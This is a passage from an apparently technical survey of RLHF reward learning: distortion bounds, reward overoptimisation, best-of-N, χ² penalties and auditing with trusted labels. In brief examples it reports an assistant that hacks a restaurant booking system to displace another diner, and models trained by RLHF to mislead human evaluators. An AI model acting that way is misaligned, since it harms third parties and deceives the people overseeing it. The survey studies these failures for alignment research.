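when there are many responses. The proof constructs a population in which every pair splits 50/50 although one response, which a small minority values highly, has a much higher average reward than the rest. If raters choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, R is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Reward learning without a KL constraint can do worse than this, but its distortion is at most the square of the bound, here 5.5, provided the two responses in each comparison are independent draws.

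With a KL constraint, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially in R. The example that shows this has three responses and depends on which pairs raters see.

| | Share of raters | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 96% | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Minority | 4% | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.96 | 0.18 | 4.4 |

Almost every comparison pits a or b against c. Response b beats c 4.9% of the time, mainly because of the minority, and a beats c 4.6% of the time, so b gets the higher proxy reward. The base policy almost never produces c, and the constraint keeps c rare, so the choice is between a and b. The policy moves to b and gets less than a fifth of the average reward of a. In a direct comparison, 70% of raters would have preferred a to b, but the learner hardly ever collects that comparison.

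At R = 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and the ratio rises to about 500. This exponential growth is less alarming than it looks, because the ratio's denominator approaches zero while the value gap rises only from 0.8 at R = 4.6 to 1.0 at R = 10. Distortion also depends on where zero reward is set, which comparisons do not determine. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the value gap unchanged but cut the ratio from 500 to about 2.

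The least favourable of these results applies to adaptive selection, because most selection rules choose the two responses in a comparison jointly. Gölz and colleagues show that when the two responses are not drawn independently, the distortion of reward learning has no upper limit for any given R. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which oversamples new and highly ranked models. They prove only that bad cases exist, and leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the base policy.

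The method of Munos and colleagues avoids this dependence on sampling. It fits a separate probability to each pair instead of a score to each response, and then looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method attains the bound of 2.34 at R = 4.6 however the learner samples the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. Training a language model cannot cover every pair of possible responses, so in practice the pairwise model has to generalise too.

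### Errors that raters share

An error that all raters share may leave no trace in the labels, whereas disagreement among raters does. Suppose all raters add the same bonus b(a) to the reward of each response a, for example because a familiar format looks more trustworthy. The log-odds of preferring a to c are then r_w(a) − r_w(c) + b(a) − b(c), which is still a logistic model, with reward r_w + b. As Xing points out, such a bias passes the loop test, and the proxy learns it in full.

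Raters can be wrong simply because they see too little. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind describes an assistant that is asked to book a table at a full restaurant. It hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared their verdicts with known solutions. The tasks were questions about reading passages (the QuALITY dataset) and programming problems (the APPS dataset). RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, meaning how often they accepted a wrong answer, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The participants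 judged single answers, so these figures do not translate directly into win rates, but they show that the evaluators' shared errors lean in one direction, so adding more raters of the same kind would not average them out.

### Guarantees that survive

However the labels depart from the logistic model, the unpenalised fit still matches them on average over the sampled pairs. If each response has its own reward, every response has as many predicted wins as actual ones. If the reward is linear in features, the prediction errors sum to zero when weighted by the difference in any one feature between the two responses. Both results hold even when the comparisons are chosen adaptively. The fit can still be wrong on individual pairs. In the cycle with equal sampling, it predicts 50% for all three pairs, although each splits 70/30.

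Bounds on true value need an assumption about how wrong the model is. Nika and colleagues keep the logistic labels but let the true reward lie outside the linear class, as long as some linear reward is within ε of it at every response. For example, a reward that is linear in frozen language-model features may not match the true reward, because the features may not be able to express it. Their bound on the value gap then has an extra 2ε term, which more data does not reduce. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) also notes that bounds under misspecification must include an approximation error that need not vanish.

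The term 2ε is too small in general because the proxy is fitted to labels that come from the true reward. It would be correct if the labels came from the nearby linear reward. In an example with one feature, three responses and ε = 0.1, raters compare only responses a and b.

| Response | Feature | Nearby linear reward | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
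| b | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The true difference between a and b is 0.1. To reproduce it with a feature difference of 0.1, the fit needs a weight of +1, although the nearby linear reward has a weight of −1. A policy that maximises the proxy chooses c and loses 1.0, five times the 0.2 that the theorem allows, with unlimited labels. The comparisons measured the feature only over a short distance, which magnified a small error tenfold. When reward differences are small, so that the logistic fit behaves like least squares, the earlier argument about coverage gives a limit of

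2ε · (1 + coverage factor)

on the loss in a context. The coverage factor here is 9, for the difference between a and c, so the limit is 2.0. Coverage therefore matters even with unlimited data if the reward class is slightly wrong, and a learner that chooses its comparisons can keep this term down by covering every direction well.

Shi and colleagues compare reward learning with DPO under the same assumption about the labels, with unlimited data drawn from the base policy. If the reward class is too narrow but the policy class contains the best penalised policy, DPO finds that policy, but reward learning may not. If only the policy class is too narrow, reward learning finds the best policy in the class, but DPO may not. Neither method handles misleading raters better, because both fit the same labels.

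The earlier bound, in terms of the largest error in any fitted reward difference, still holds for arbitrary labels, including with the penalised loss. It needs no assumption about the raters, but no one can determine the size of that error from comparisons alone. In the running example, the error is about 10 in both worlds.

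## How optimising the proxy changes the true value

An error in the proxy reduces true value only if the policy acts on it. At λ = 0 the policy ignores the proxy, so even an error of 10 does no harm. As λ grows, the policy relies more on the proxy, and true value can rise, level off or fall.

### The covariance identity

The policy with optimisation strength λ is π_λ(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp(λ r̂(x, a)). A small increase in λ changes the logarithm of each probability at the rate

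d log π_λ(a|x) / dλ = r̂(x, a) − E_{π_λ}[ r̂ | x ],

where the second term comes from making the probabilities sum to 1 again. A response gains probability if its proxy reward is above the policy's current average for that prompt, and loses probability otherwise. Multiplying by π_λ(a|x) · r_w(x, a), summing over responses and averaging over contexts gives

dV_w(π_λ)/dλ = E_x[ Cov_{a∼π_λ}( r_w(x, a), r̂(x, a) ) ].

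True value rises while the covariance between r_w and r̂, averaged over prompts, is positive, and falls when it is negative. Replacing r_w with r̂ gives the rate at which the proxy value changes. This rate is a variance, so it is never negative. The proxy error changes at the difference between the two rates.

The responses in this covariance come from the current policy, not the base policy. So if a proxy agrees well with the true reward on typical responses from the base policy, only the first small step is guaranteed to raise true value.

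### The running example at different strengths

With only two responses and a reward of zero for a0, the covariance on a prompt is the true reward of a1 times its proxy reward times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a1. The proxy reward of a1 is 1 on easy prompts and 0.405 on hard ones. In world −, where a1 has a true reward of −10 on hard prompts, the identity gives

dV_−/dλ = 0.95 · p(1 − p) − 0.203 · q(1 − q), with p = σ(λ) and q = σ(0.405λ).

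At λ = 0 the rate is 0.2375 − 0.0507 ≈ 0.187, so the gain on easy prompts outweighs the loss on hard ones. As λ grows, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−λ), while q(1 − q) shrinks more slowly, roughly like e^(−0.405λ). The policy soon gives a1 on nearly all easy prompts, and most of the remaining change happens on hard ones.

| λ | Proxy value | True value in world − | True value in world + |
|---|---|---|---|
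| 0 | 0.485 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.395 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.851 | 0.491 | 1.183 |
| 3.3 | 0.932 | 0.520 | 1.312 |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.502 | 1.385 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.458 | 1.441 |
| ∞ | 0.970 | 0.450 | 1.450 |

In world −, true value peaks at about 0.52 near λ = 3.3, where the policy gives the full answer on 96% of easy prompts and 79% of hard ones. As λ increases further, true value falls towards 0.45 while the proxy value keeps rising. This decline is not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because even at λ = ∞ the policy has twice the true value of the base policy. In world +, optimising the same proxy does no harm at any strength.

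Stopping at λ = 3.3 would lose 0.14 in world +, and we can't tell from the comparisons which world is the actual one. It would also only partly close the value gap in world −, where 0.43 would remain. A policy that gives the full answer on easy prompts and picks at random on hard ones loses only 0.25 in either world. No value of λ produces that policy, because the same λ applies to every prompt.

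Gaikwad derives the same kind of identity but tilts the distribution of contexts instead of responses, giving context x a weight proportional to exp(λ · [r̂(x, a1) − r̂(x, a0)]). According to the paper, stronger optimisation then shifts weight towards the hard contexts. A chatbot does not choose its prompts, so their distribution stays the same however strongly developers optimise the chatbot. In the running example, this reweighting would even shift weight away from the hard prompts, because they have the smaller proxy difference. Their share would drop from 5% to 0.7% at λ = 3.3, while the actual policy gives more and more harmful answers. The calculation would make more sense for a system that influences which situations it meets, such as a recommender.

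Gaikwad's planned test also measures true value only in world +. In that world, raters are right more often than not on hard contexts, so with enough labels there would be no reason to expect true value to decline.

### Rare responses with inflated scores

In the running example, the harmful response is common and slightly overrated. True value falls much more steeply when the harmful response is rare and greatly overrated. In the earlier example, the three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and −5 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 5. Suppose the base policy gives the third response once in ten thousand tries and the other two equally often, so its true value is 0.50. True value rises to 0.69 at λ = 1, then falls to −1.1 at λ = 2 and −4.8 at λ = 3. It falls because the third response's weight is multiplied by e^(5λ), which is 148 at λ = 1 and 22,000 at λ = 2.

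*Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It uses only the order of the scores, so a top proxy reward of 5 has no more effect than one of 1.1. With N = 10, the true value is 0.99, much higher than π_λ achieves at any strength. But a larger N makes the third response more likely to be among the candidates, and the true value falls to 0.43 at N = 1,000 and −2.8 at N = 10,000.

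### Experiments with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes the usual course of events with a fixed learned reward: this 2023 paper notes that true reward improves for an initial period and then often gets worse. Gao and colleagues had measured that course systematically a year earlier. They optimised policies against proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters and recorded the gold reward as a function of d = √KL(π ‖ π_0). Two formulas fitted the results:

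d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, where the coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker and came later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

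In these experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

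The covariance identity explains the initial growth. Suppose that, among the base policy's responses to a prompt, the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal with standard deviations σ and s and correlation ρ. (σ without an argument is a standard deviation here, not the sigmoid.) Exponential weighting shifts the mean of a normal distribution but leaves the covariance unchanged, so true value rises at the constant rate ρσs. The divergence is λ²s²/2. At divergence K, the gain in true value is therefore

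ρσ√(2K),

which is proportional to d and never turns down if ρ is positive. Gao and colleagues make a related point: if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would always rise along with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy no longer tracks the gold reward.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

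Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects these curves. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has an independent normal reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response an admissible answer with probability p. The learner gets M comparisons, and its policy may diverge from the base policy by at most K. Then no policy can raise average true reward above μ by more than

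σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first half of the proof compares the learner's policy with the base policy, which chooses without knowing the rewards. For any quantity f and distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let f be t times the chosen response's reward advantage over μ, for some t > 0. The chosen reward is normal under the base policy, so that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

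The second half of the argument uses the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the others, whose expected reward is μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, so the gain cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal variables, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit applies even to a learner that knows the exact reward of every compared response, which is why the formula is the same for noisy and error-free labels.

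The limit grows very slowly with M. When p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases it by 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, because a divergence budget K well above log(pM) cannot add anything.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable dataset, base policy and proxy achieve a gain of order σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which for large budgets is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Their proxy is the average true reward given the labels, which makes the expected gains in true and proxy value equal, so a larger K never lowers the expected true value. The theory therefore predicts that the true value plateaus. It can decline only if the proxy is not such an average, and fitted neural networks generally are not.

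In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each training prompt had 300 comparisons between responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, and the total ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They used best-of-N up to N = 8,192, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8. They also tested *tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses by exp(λ r̂) to approximate π_λ. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones.

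For each proxy, they took the highest average gold reward at any N or λ, then fitted a + b·f(M) to these values across ten dataset sizes. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for seven of the ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Error-free | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Error-free | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
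| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Error-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiments clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. With the smallest proxy, log M fits slightly better in both noisy settings, but none of the four differences in fit between the two functions is statistically significant. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, √log M fits significantly better. Ten points could hardly settle the question, because over this range √log M departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its total rise.

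The number of comparisons per prompt was fixed, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curves may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels. Choosing the best N or λ also required the gold reward, so a developer who has only the proxy doesn't know where the peak is and may get worse results than these curves show.

The theory also assumes that the learner picks its pairs without regard to the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work. Within their model, the upper limit would still hold under adaptive selection if the base policy does not depend on which responses the raters compared, because a response's reward is still a fresh draw when the response is first compared. But the achievable gain could come closer to that limit. With error-free labels, 300,000 comparisons fixed in advance cover every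 pair among 774 responses, as in their construction, while a sorting procedure that chooses each comparison based on earlier results can rank about 20,000. If every response suits every prompt, this would raise the achievable gain from roughly 3.6σ to 4.5σ, to leading order, against a limit of 5.2σ.

All of this concerns labels that come from the gold reward itself, unlike those on the hard prompts of the running example.

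### A guarantee from correlation and χ² divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues connect proxy gain to true gain without assuming anything about how the labels arose. Let ρ > 0 be the correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. Let G_w and Ĝ be a policy's gains in true and proxy value, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

G_w ≥ (1/ρ) · [ Ĝ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ²(π ‖ π_0) ) ].

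The *χ² divergence* is the average of π(a|x)/π_0(a|x) over the new policy's own responses, minus 1. The bound follows from standardising both rewards and writing the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most √χ². Any proxy gain larger than the remainder can account for must come from the true reward.

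Each prompt's average reward should be subtracted before the correlation ρ is computed. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes ρ but not the policy, and a proxy that only predicted which prompts tend to get good answers could correlate well with the true reward without helping to choose among responses. After this correction, the gain that the bound guarantees for π_λ at small λ is between half and all of the actual gain.

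In world − of the running example, ρ is 0.31, and the bound guarantees that even the policy at λ = ∞ gains at least 0.16. That policy actually gains 0.225. In the three-response example, ρ is 0.98, but the policy that always gives the third response has a χ² divergence of 9,999, so the bound allows a loss of 5.56. The actual loss is 5.50, which shows that a loss of this size is possible even when the correlation on base responses is high.

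That policy's KL divergence is only 9.2, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio and χ² with the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ². In their language model experiment, median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after optimisation without a penalty. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. That 0.13 difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), though the χ² runs varied less.

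In tasks with many steps, it mattered more which changes from the base policy were penalised. For an insulin controller, penalising changes in individual actions left the patient no better off than under the base policy, because small changes in dose accumulated and led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the states and actions that the controller actually reached gave most of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

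Using the bound requires knowing ρ, which comparisons do not always determine. The labels in worlds + and − are identical, but ρ is 0.48 in one and 0.31 in the other. If the harm on hard prompts in world − were 50 instead of 10, ρ would be negative and the bound would not apply, even though the labels might not change.

### Best-of-N and coverage

A different guarantee uses ε, the proxy reward's root-mean-square error over the base policy π_0's responses to a prompt x. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well any method can choose a response given a proxy with this error. Let C be the average of π*(a|x)/π_0(a|x) over responses a drawn from a comparison policy π*. If π* always gives one response that π_0 gives half the time, C is 2.

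For best-of-N, they bound the shortfall relative to π* by a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + ε√N,

once N is at least a constant times C · log(R/ε), where R is the range of rewards. The first term covers the risk that no good response is among the candidates. The second covers selection by a wrong score. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error over its chosen responses is at most ε√N. In the three-response example, where ε is 0.1, this bound reaches 10 at N = 10,000. That is the full error on the third response, which best-of-N then picks 63% of the time.

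Choosing N well balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do no better in general, whereas the best possible method reduces the shortfall to √C · ε. With C = R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. If no response is more than C_∞ times as likely under π* as under the base policy, best-of-N also reaches order ε, with N of about C_∞ · log(R/ε). In the example, that formula gives 9, and the true value peaks at N = 10.

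Their alternative implements the pessimism discussed earlier through a χ² penalty with weight β. The resulting policy is

π(a|x) = π_0(a|x) · max{ 0, r̂(x, a) − c(x) }/β,

where c(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's weight grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. With the recommended β = ε/√C, about 0.07 in the example, this policy gives the third response only 0.6% of the time, although it has by far the highest proxy reward, and its true value is 0.96. Sampling more candidates brings the method closer to this policy instead of pushing it further towards high scores, so the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy under best-of-N first rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method stayed level at large N.

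The drawback is that someone has to choose β, and the best choice depends on ε and C. Setting β below 0.0004 would result in the third response every time. On the hard prompts of the running example, ε is about 7 in both worlds, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

The guarantees so far limit how far the policy moves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with no such limit. The agent learns how its environment works, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. This reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer has to fix it before the agent learns which outcomes are attainable.

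Their measure of disaster lies between two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge achieves V_0, because an untrained robot just falls over and harms little. A capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward does much worse, near zero, because it rearranges the world in pursuit of something nobody wants. Performance below a threshold V† between these two levels counts as catastrophic. To stay above it on average, the proxy must contain at least

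(1/p_att) · KL( V† ‖ v )

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, the KL divergence is between coins with these two probabilities of heads, and p_att is the largest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome.

With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable with probability at most one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. Each binary label carries at most one bit, so this takes at least 2.3 million comparisons if the choice of pairs reveals nothing about the true reward. The factor 1/p_att arises because the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly in case the first ones turn out to be unattainable.

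The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reward gives no information about another. Reward models are useful because this is false. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, where p_att becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that this changes little, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if attainability varies within a large group, the agent can nearly always reach some member of it, and the requirement falls to a few bits. Their conclusion that almost any fixed objective leads to catastrophe depends heavily on this assumption.

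A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with the same KL penalty as π_λ. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some λ > 0 achieve more than V_0, however few bits the designer can supply. This is unsurprising given the covariance identity, since any proxy that covaries positively with the true reward under the base policy raises true value at first. The theorem does not give a way to find a suitable λ.

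### New comparisons from the current policy

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent acts, but leave the analysis to future work. In RLHF this means repeatedly sampling responses from the current policy, having raters compare them, refitting the proxy and optimising again. Wu and colleagues' greedy learner works this way.

The cycle helps with rare, overrated responses because optimisation makes them common enough for raters to see. In the three-response example, 1,000 comparisons between base responses would include the third response 0.2 times on average. At λ = 1 the policy produces it 0.8% of the time, so 1,000 comparisons between the policy's responses would include it about 16 times. If raters follow the logistic model, the third response loses nearly all of those comparisons, and the refitted proxy no longer ranks it first.

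Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit of repeated rounds. If the coefficients stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, the final gold reward rises by β · d · log k. Going from one round to three would then help as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold reward model and found that the decline weakened from round to round and improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

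That paper also found that restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation. This may be because, under the formula for π_λ, the exponents add up if each round instead penalises divergence from the previous policy. Thirty rounds at λ = 0.33 then amount to one round at λ = 10 when the proxies agree. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns against penalising divergence from the previous policy because the policy collapses onto the responses with the highest reward.

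New comparisons can also be chosen adaptively. In each round, one baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) samples up to 200 recordings of the current policy's behaviour, adds some from a safe reference policy, and collects comparisons for the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Including the reference policy lets raters compare new behaviour with behaviour known to be acceptable. The cycle still cannot correct errors on responses that neither policy produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit for preference learning on a model's own outputs.

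In the running example, collecting comparisons repeatedly changes nothing, because the base policy already gives both responses on hard prompts. New comparisons produce the same 60% majority for a1.

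## Measuring the gap with trusted labels

To measure how much of a finished policy's gain in proxy value is real, its developer needs someone more reliable than the usual raters to judge some of the policy's responses. For example, a pharmacist could judge the answers to questions about drug doses. These judgments, called *trusted labels*, are expensive, so the aim is to learn as much as possible from a small sample.

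### Auditing a finished policy

For each audit, the developer draws a context x_i from μ, a response a_i from the policy π and a response b_i from the base policy π_0. The expert grades the difference in true reward, g_i = r_w(x_i, a_i) − r_w(x_i, b_i). The average of m such grades estimates the true gain. The proxy gain needs no expert, because the developer can compute it on as many prompts as necessary. The proxy error is then approximately

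D̂ = [V̂(π) − V̂(π_0)] − (1/m) ∑_i g_i.

This estimate is unbiased however the ordinary raters behaved. If the grades all lie in an interval of width S, Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds the chance of a large error:

P( |D̂ − D_w(π)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²/S²).

Solving for m gives S² ln(2/δ)/(2t²) audits for a margin of t with confidence 1 − δ. If the grades span one unit, this comes to 738 audits for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

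The grades in the running example span far more. In world −, the policy that always gives the full answer a1 gets a grade of 0 if the base policy also gave a1. Otherwise it gets 1 on an easy prompt and −10 on a hard one. These grades span 11, so the same margin takes about 89,000 audits. An auditor who can't rule out world + must also allow for a grade of +10, which raises the number to 295,000.

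Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst-case spread of grades within the interval. With the actual variance of 2.9, the usual normal approximation gives a sample size of only about 4,500 audits. But the auditor has to estimate that variance from the same sample. Fifty audits have a 28% chance of containing no grade of −10, in which case the estimated variance would be less than a tenth of the true value.

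The expert also has to grade the size of the difference. If the expert only said which response is better, a1 would beat a0 on 95% of prompts in world −, and the loss of 10 on the other 5% would count no more than a loss of 1. Random errors in the grades only widen the margin, but any bias in them directly biases D̂.

A developer who audits 100 policies on the same prompts and keeps the one that scores highest needs a bound that holds for all 100 at once. That takes 1,659 audited prompts instead of 738, and each prompt needs a grade for every policy. Even a perfect audit of π does not give the value gap, because the gap also depends on the unknown best policy.

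### Rare and costly contexts

If a type of context makes up 5% of prompts, it takes 59 random audits to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If it makes up 1%, it takes 299. One example may be enough to reveal a problem, but not to measure the average loss.

Auditing rare, high-stakes contexts separately takes far fewer audits, provided each group's average is weighted by its share of the prompts. The best allocation under Hoeffding's inequality gives each group audits in proportion to its share times its span. The weighted average of the groups' spans then replaces the overall span S. For the policy above, that average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, so about 1,550 audits are enough, a third of them on hard prompts. If the auditor has to allow for both worlds, about 2,800 audits are needed instead of 295,000. This method requires knowing which prompts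 belong to the high-stakes group.

### Cheap labels corrected by trusted ones

Rearranged, the audit estimates true gain as the proxy gain on many prompts minus the average proxy error on the audited ones. This is a special case of *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general estimator for an average. With f for the cheap label, g for the trusted one and c for an adjustable weight, it is

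c · (mean of f on unaudited cases) + (mean of g − c·f on audited cases).

The two terms in f cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed c, even if the cheap labels are badly biased. At c = 0, the estimate does not use the cheap labels. With plenty of cheap labels and the best c, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between f and g.

In the running example, the proxy's own reward differences can serve as automatic labels. Their squared correlation with the expert's grades is 0.10 in world −, so using them reduces the number of audits needed by only about a tenth. Nearly all the variance comes from the hard prompts, where the proxy is wrong. Automatic labels therefore reduce the number of audits least when the proxy misses the largest losses, which is when an audit matters most.

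Sargent and colleagues extend the method to comparisons chosen adaptively. Their estimator, PP-Rank, adds the verdicts of a language-model judge to their probability-weighted fit. They tested it by ranking ten language models with 10,000 comparisons and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge had assessed. Confidence intervals for the scores were 19% narrower than with the 10,000 comparisons alone, and the mean squared error was 36% lower. A reward model simulated the human preferences in this test. Under the same selection rule, an earlier prediction-powered method without the probability weights produced 90% intervals that almost never contained the true difference for at least one pair of models.

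Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, whatever correction is used. Sargent and colleagues also prove that human sampling can't be phased out. If people's choices on a pair are noisy and the probability of asking about that pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can keep improving at the usual 1/√n rate.

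*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) instead aims to produce a complete dataset that mixes expert and cheap labels and has a small overall error with high probability. This guarantee suits uses where all mistakes matter about equally. In the running example, a dataset that is wrong on every hard prompt has an error of only 5% if every label counts equally.

### The calibration oracle

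Auditing high-loss contexts separately requires a way to recognise them. Gaikwad studies an idealised way, the *calibration oracle*, which marks each context as reliable or unreliable but gives no information about the right answer. The learner waits for contexts marked unreliable, collects one label on each, and follows the majority.

If a label points to the actual world with probability 1/2 + ε, the majority of T labels is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). Let γ be the average value lost by acting on the wrong world. The expected loss is then at most γ · exp(−2Tε²), which falls to a target η at T = ln(γ/η)/(2ε²). Since a share α of contexts is flagged, the learner needs about

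(1/(2αε²)) · ln(γ/η)

contexts. With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, that is 3,912 contexts but only 196 labels. Gaikwad calls the larger number the query complexity, although the learner has no reason to ask about unflagged contexts.

The proof works only if the labels differ between the two worlds. In the running example they don't, because raters prefer a1 on 60% of hard prompts in both worlds. The oracle lets the learner collect labels on exactly the right prompts, but the majority will still favour a1 whether it collects 196 labels or 196,000. The learner therefore loses 0.5 in world −, not the guaranteed 0.01.

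In an earlier version, Gaikwad also relies on the majority, although the raters in that version are usually wrong on hard contexts.

A better source of labels would help. An expert who is right 95% of the time has ε = 0.45, and the same formula then gives a requirement of ten labels, from about 200 contexts. The flag shows where to use the expert's time, and the expert's answers identify the world.

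Even without an expert's labels in training, the policy can use a flag to choose at random on flagged prompts, which limits the loss to 0.25 in either world. Gaikwad's appendix also lets the policy abstain and pass the prompt to a person, for a penalty between 0 and 1. If that person answers correctly, passing on every hard prompt gives an average penalty of at most 0.05.

### Flaggers that make mistakes

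A real flagger misses some hard contexts and flags some easy ones. Gaikwad's third theorem covers a flagger that catches a share τ of the hard contexts and wrongly flags a share φ of the easy ones. It says the learner needs at least 1/τ times as many contexts as with the oracle. The proof begins with the share of flagged contexts that are really hard,

p = ατ / (ατ + (1 − α)φ),

and asserts that p ≤ τ. This fails for a flagger without false positives. If φ = 0, then p = 1, which exceeds any τ below 1. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.8, the inequality fails whenever φ is below about 1%.

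The next step replaces T/p with T/(ατ), wrongly treating the second number as smaller. It is larger unless the flagger flags everything, because T/p counts only flagged contexts and T/(ατ) counts all contexts offered. Collecting T hard contexts does take T/(ατ) offered contexts on average. But T comes from an upper bound on the error probability, so T hard contexts are enough, and the proof does not show that fewer would fail.

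The theorem also leaves out most of the harm from false positives. The learner can't tell which flagged contexts are easy, so labels from the easy ones dilute the majority. If easy labels are 50/50, as in Gaikwad's model, the lead in the flagged sample shrinks from ε to pε. The table shows how many labels and contexts are enough to reach the same target with this smaller lead.

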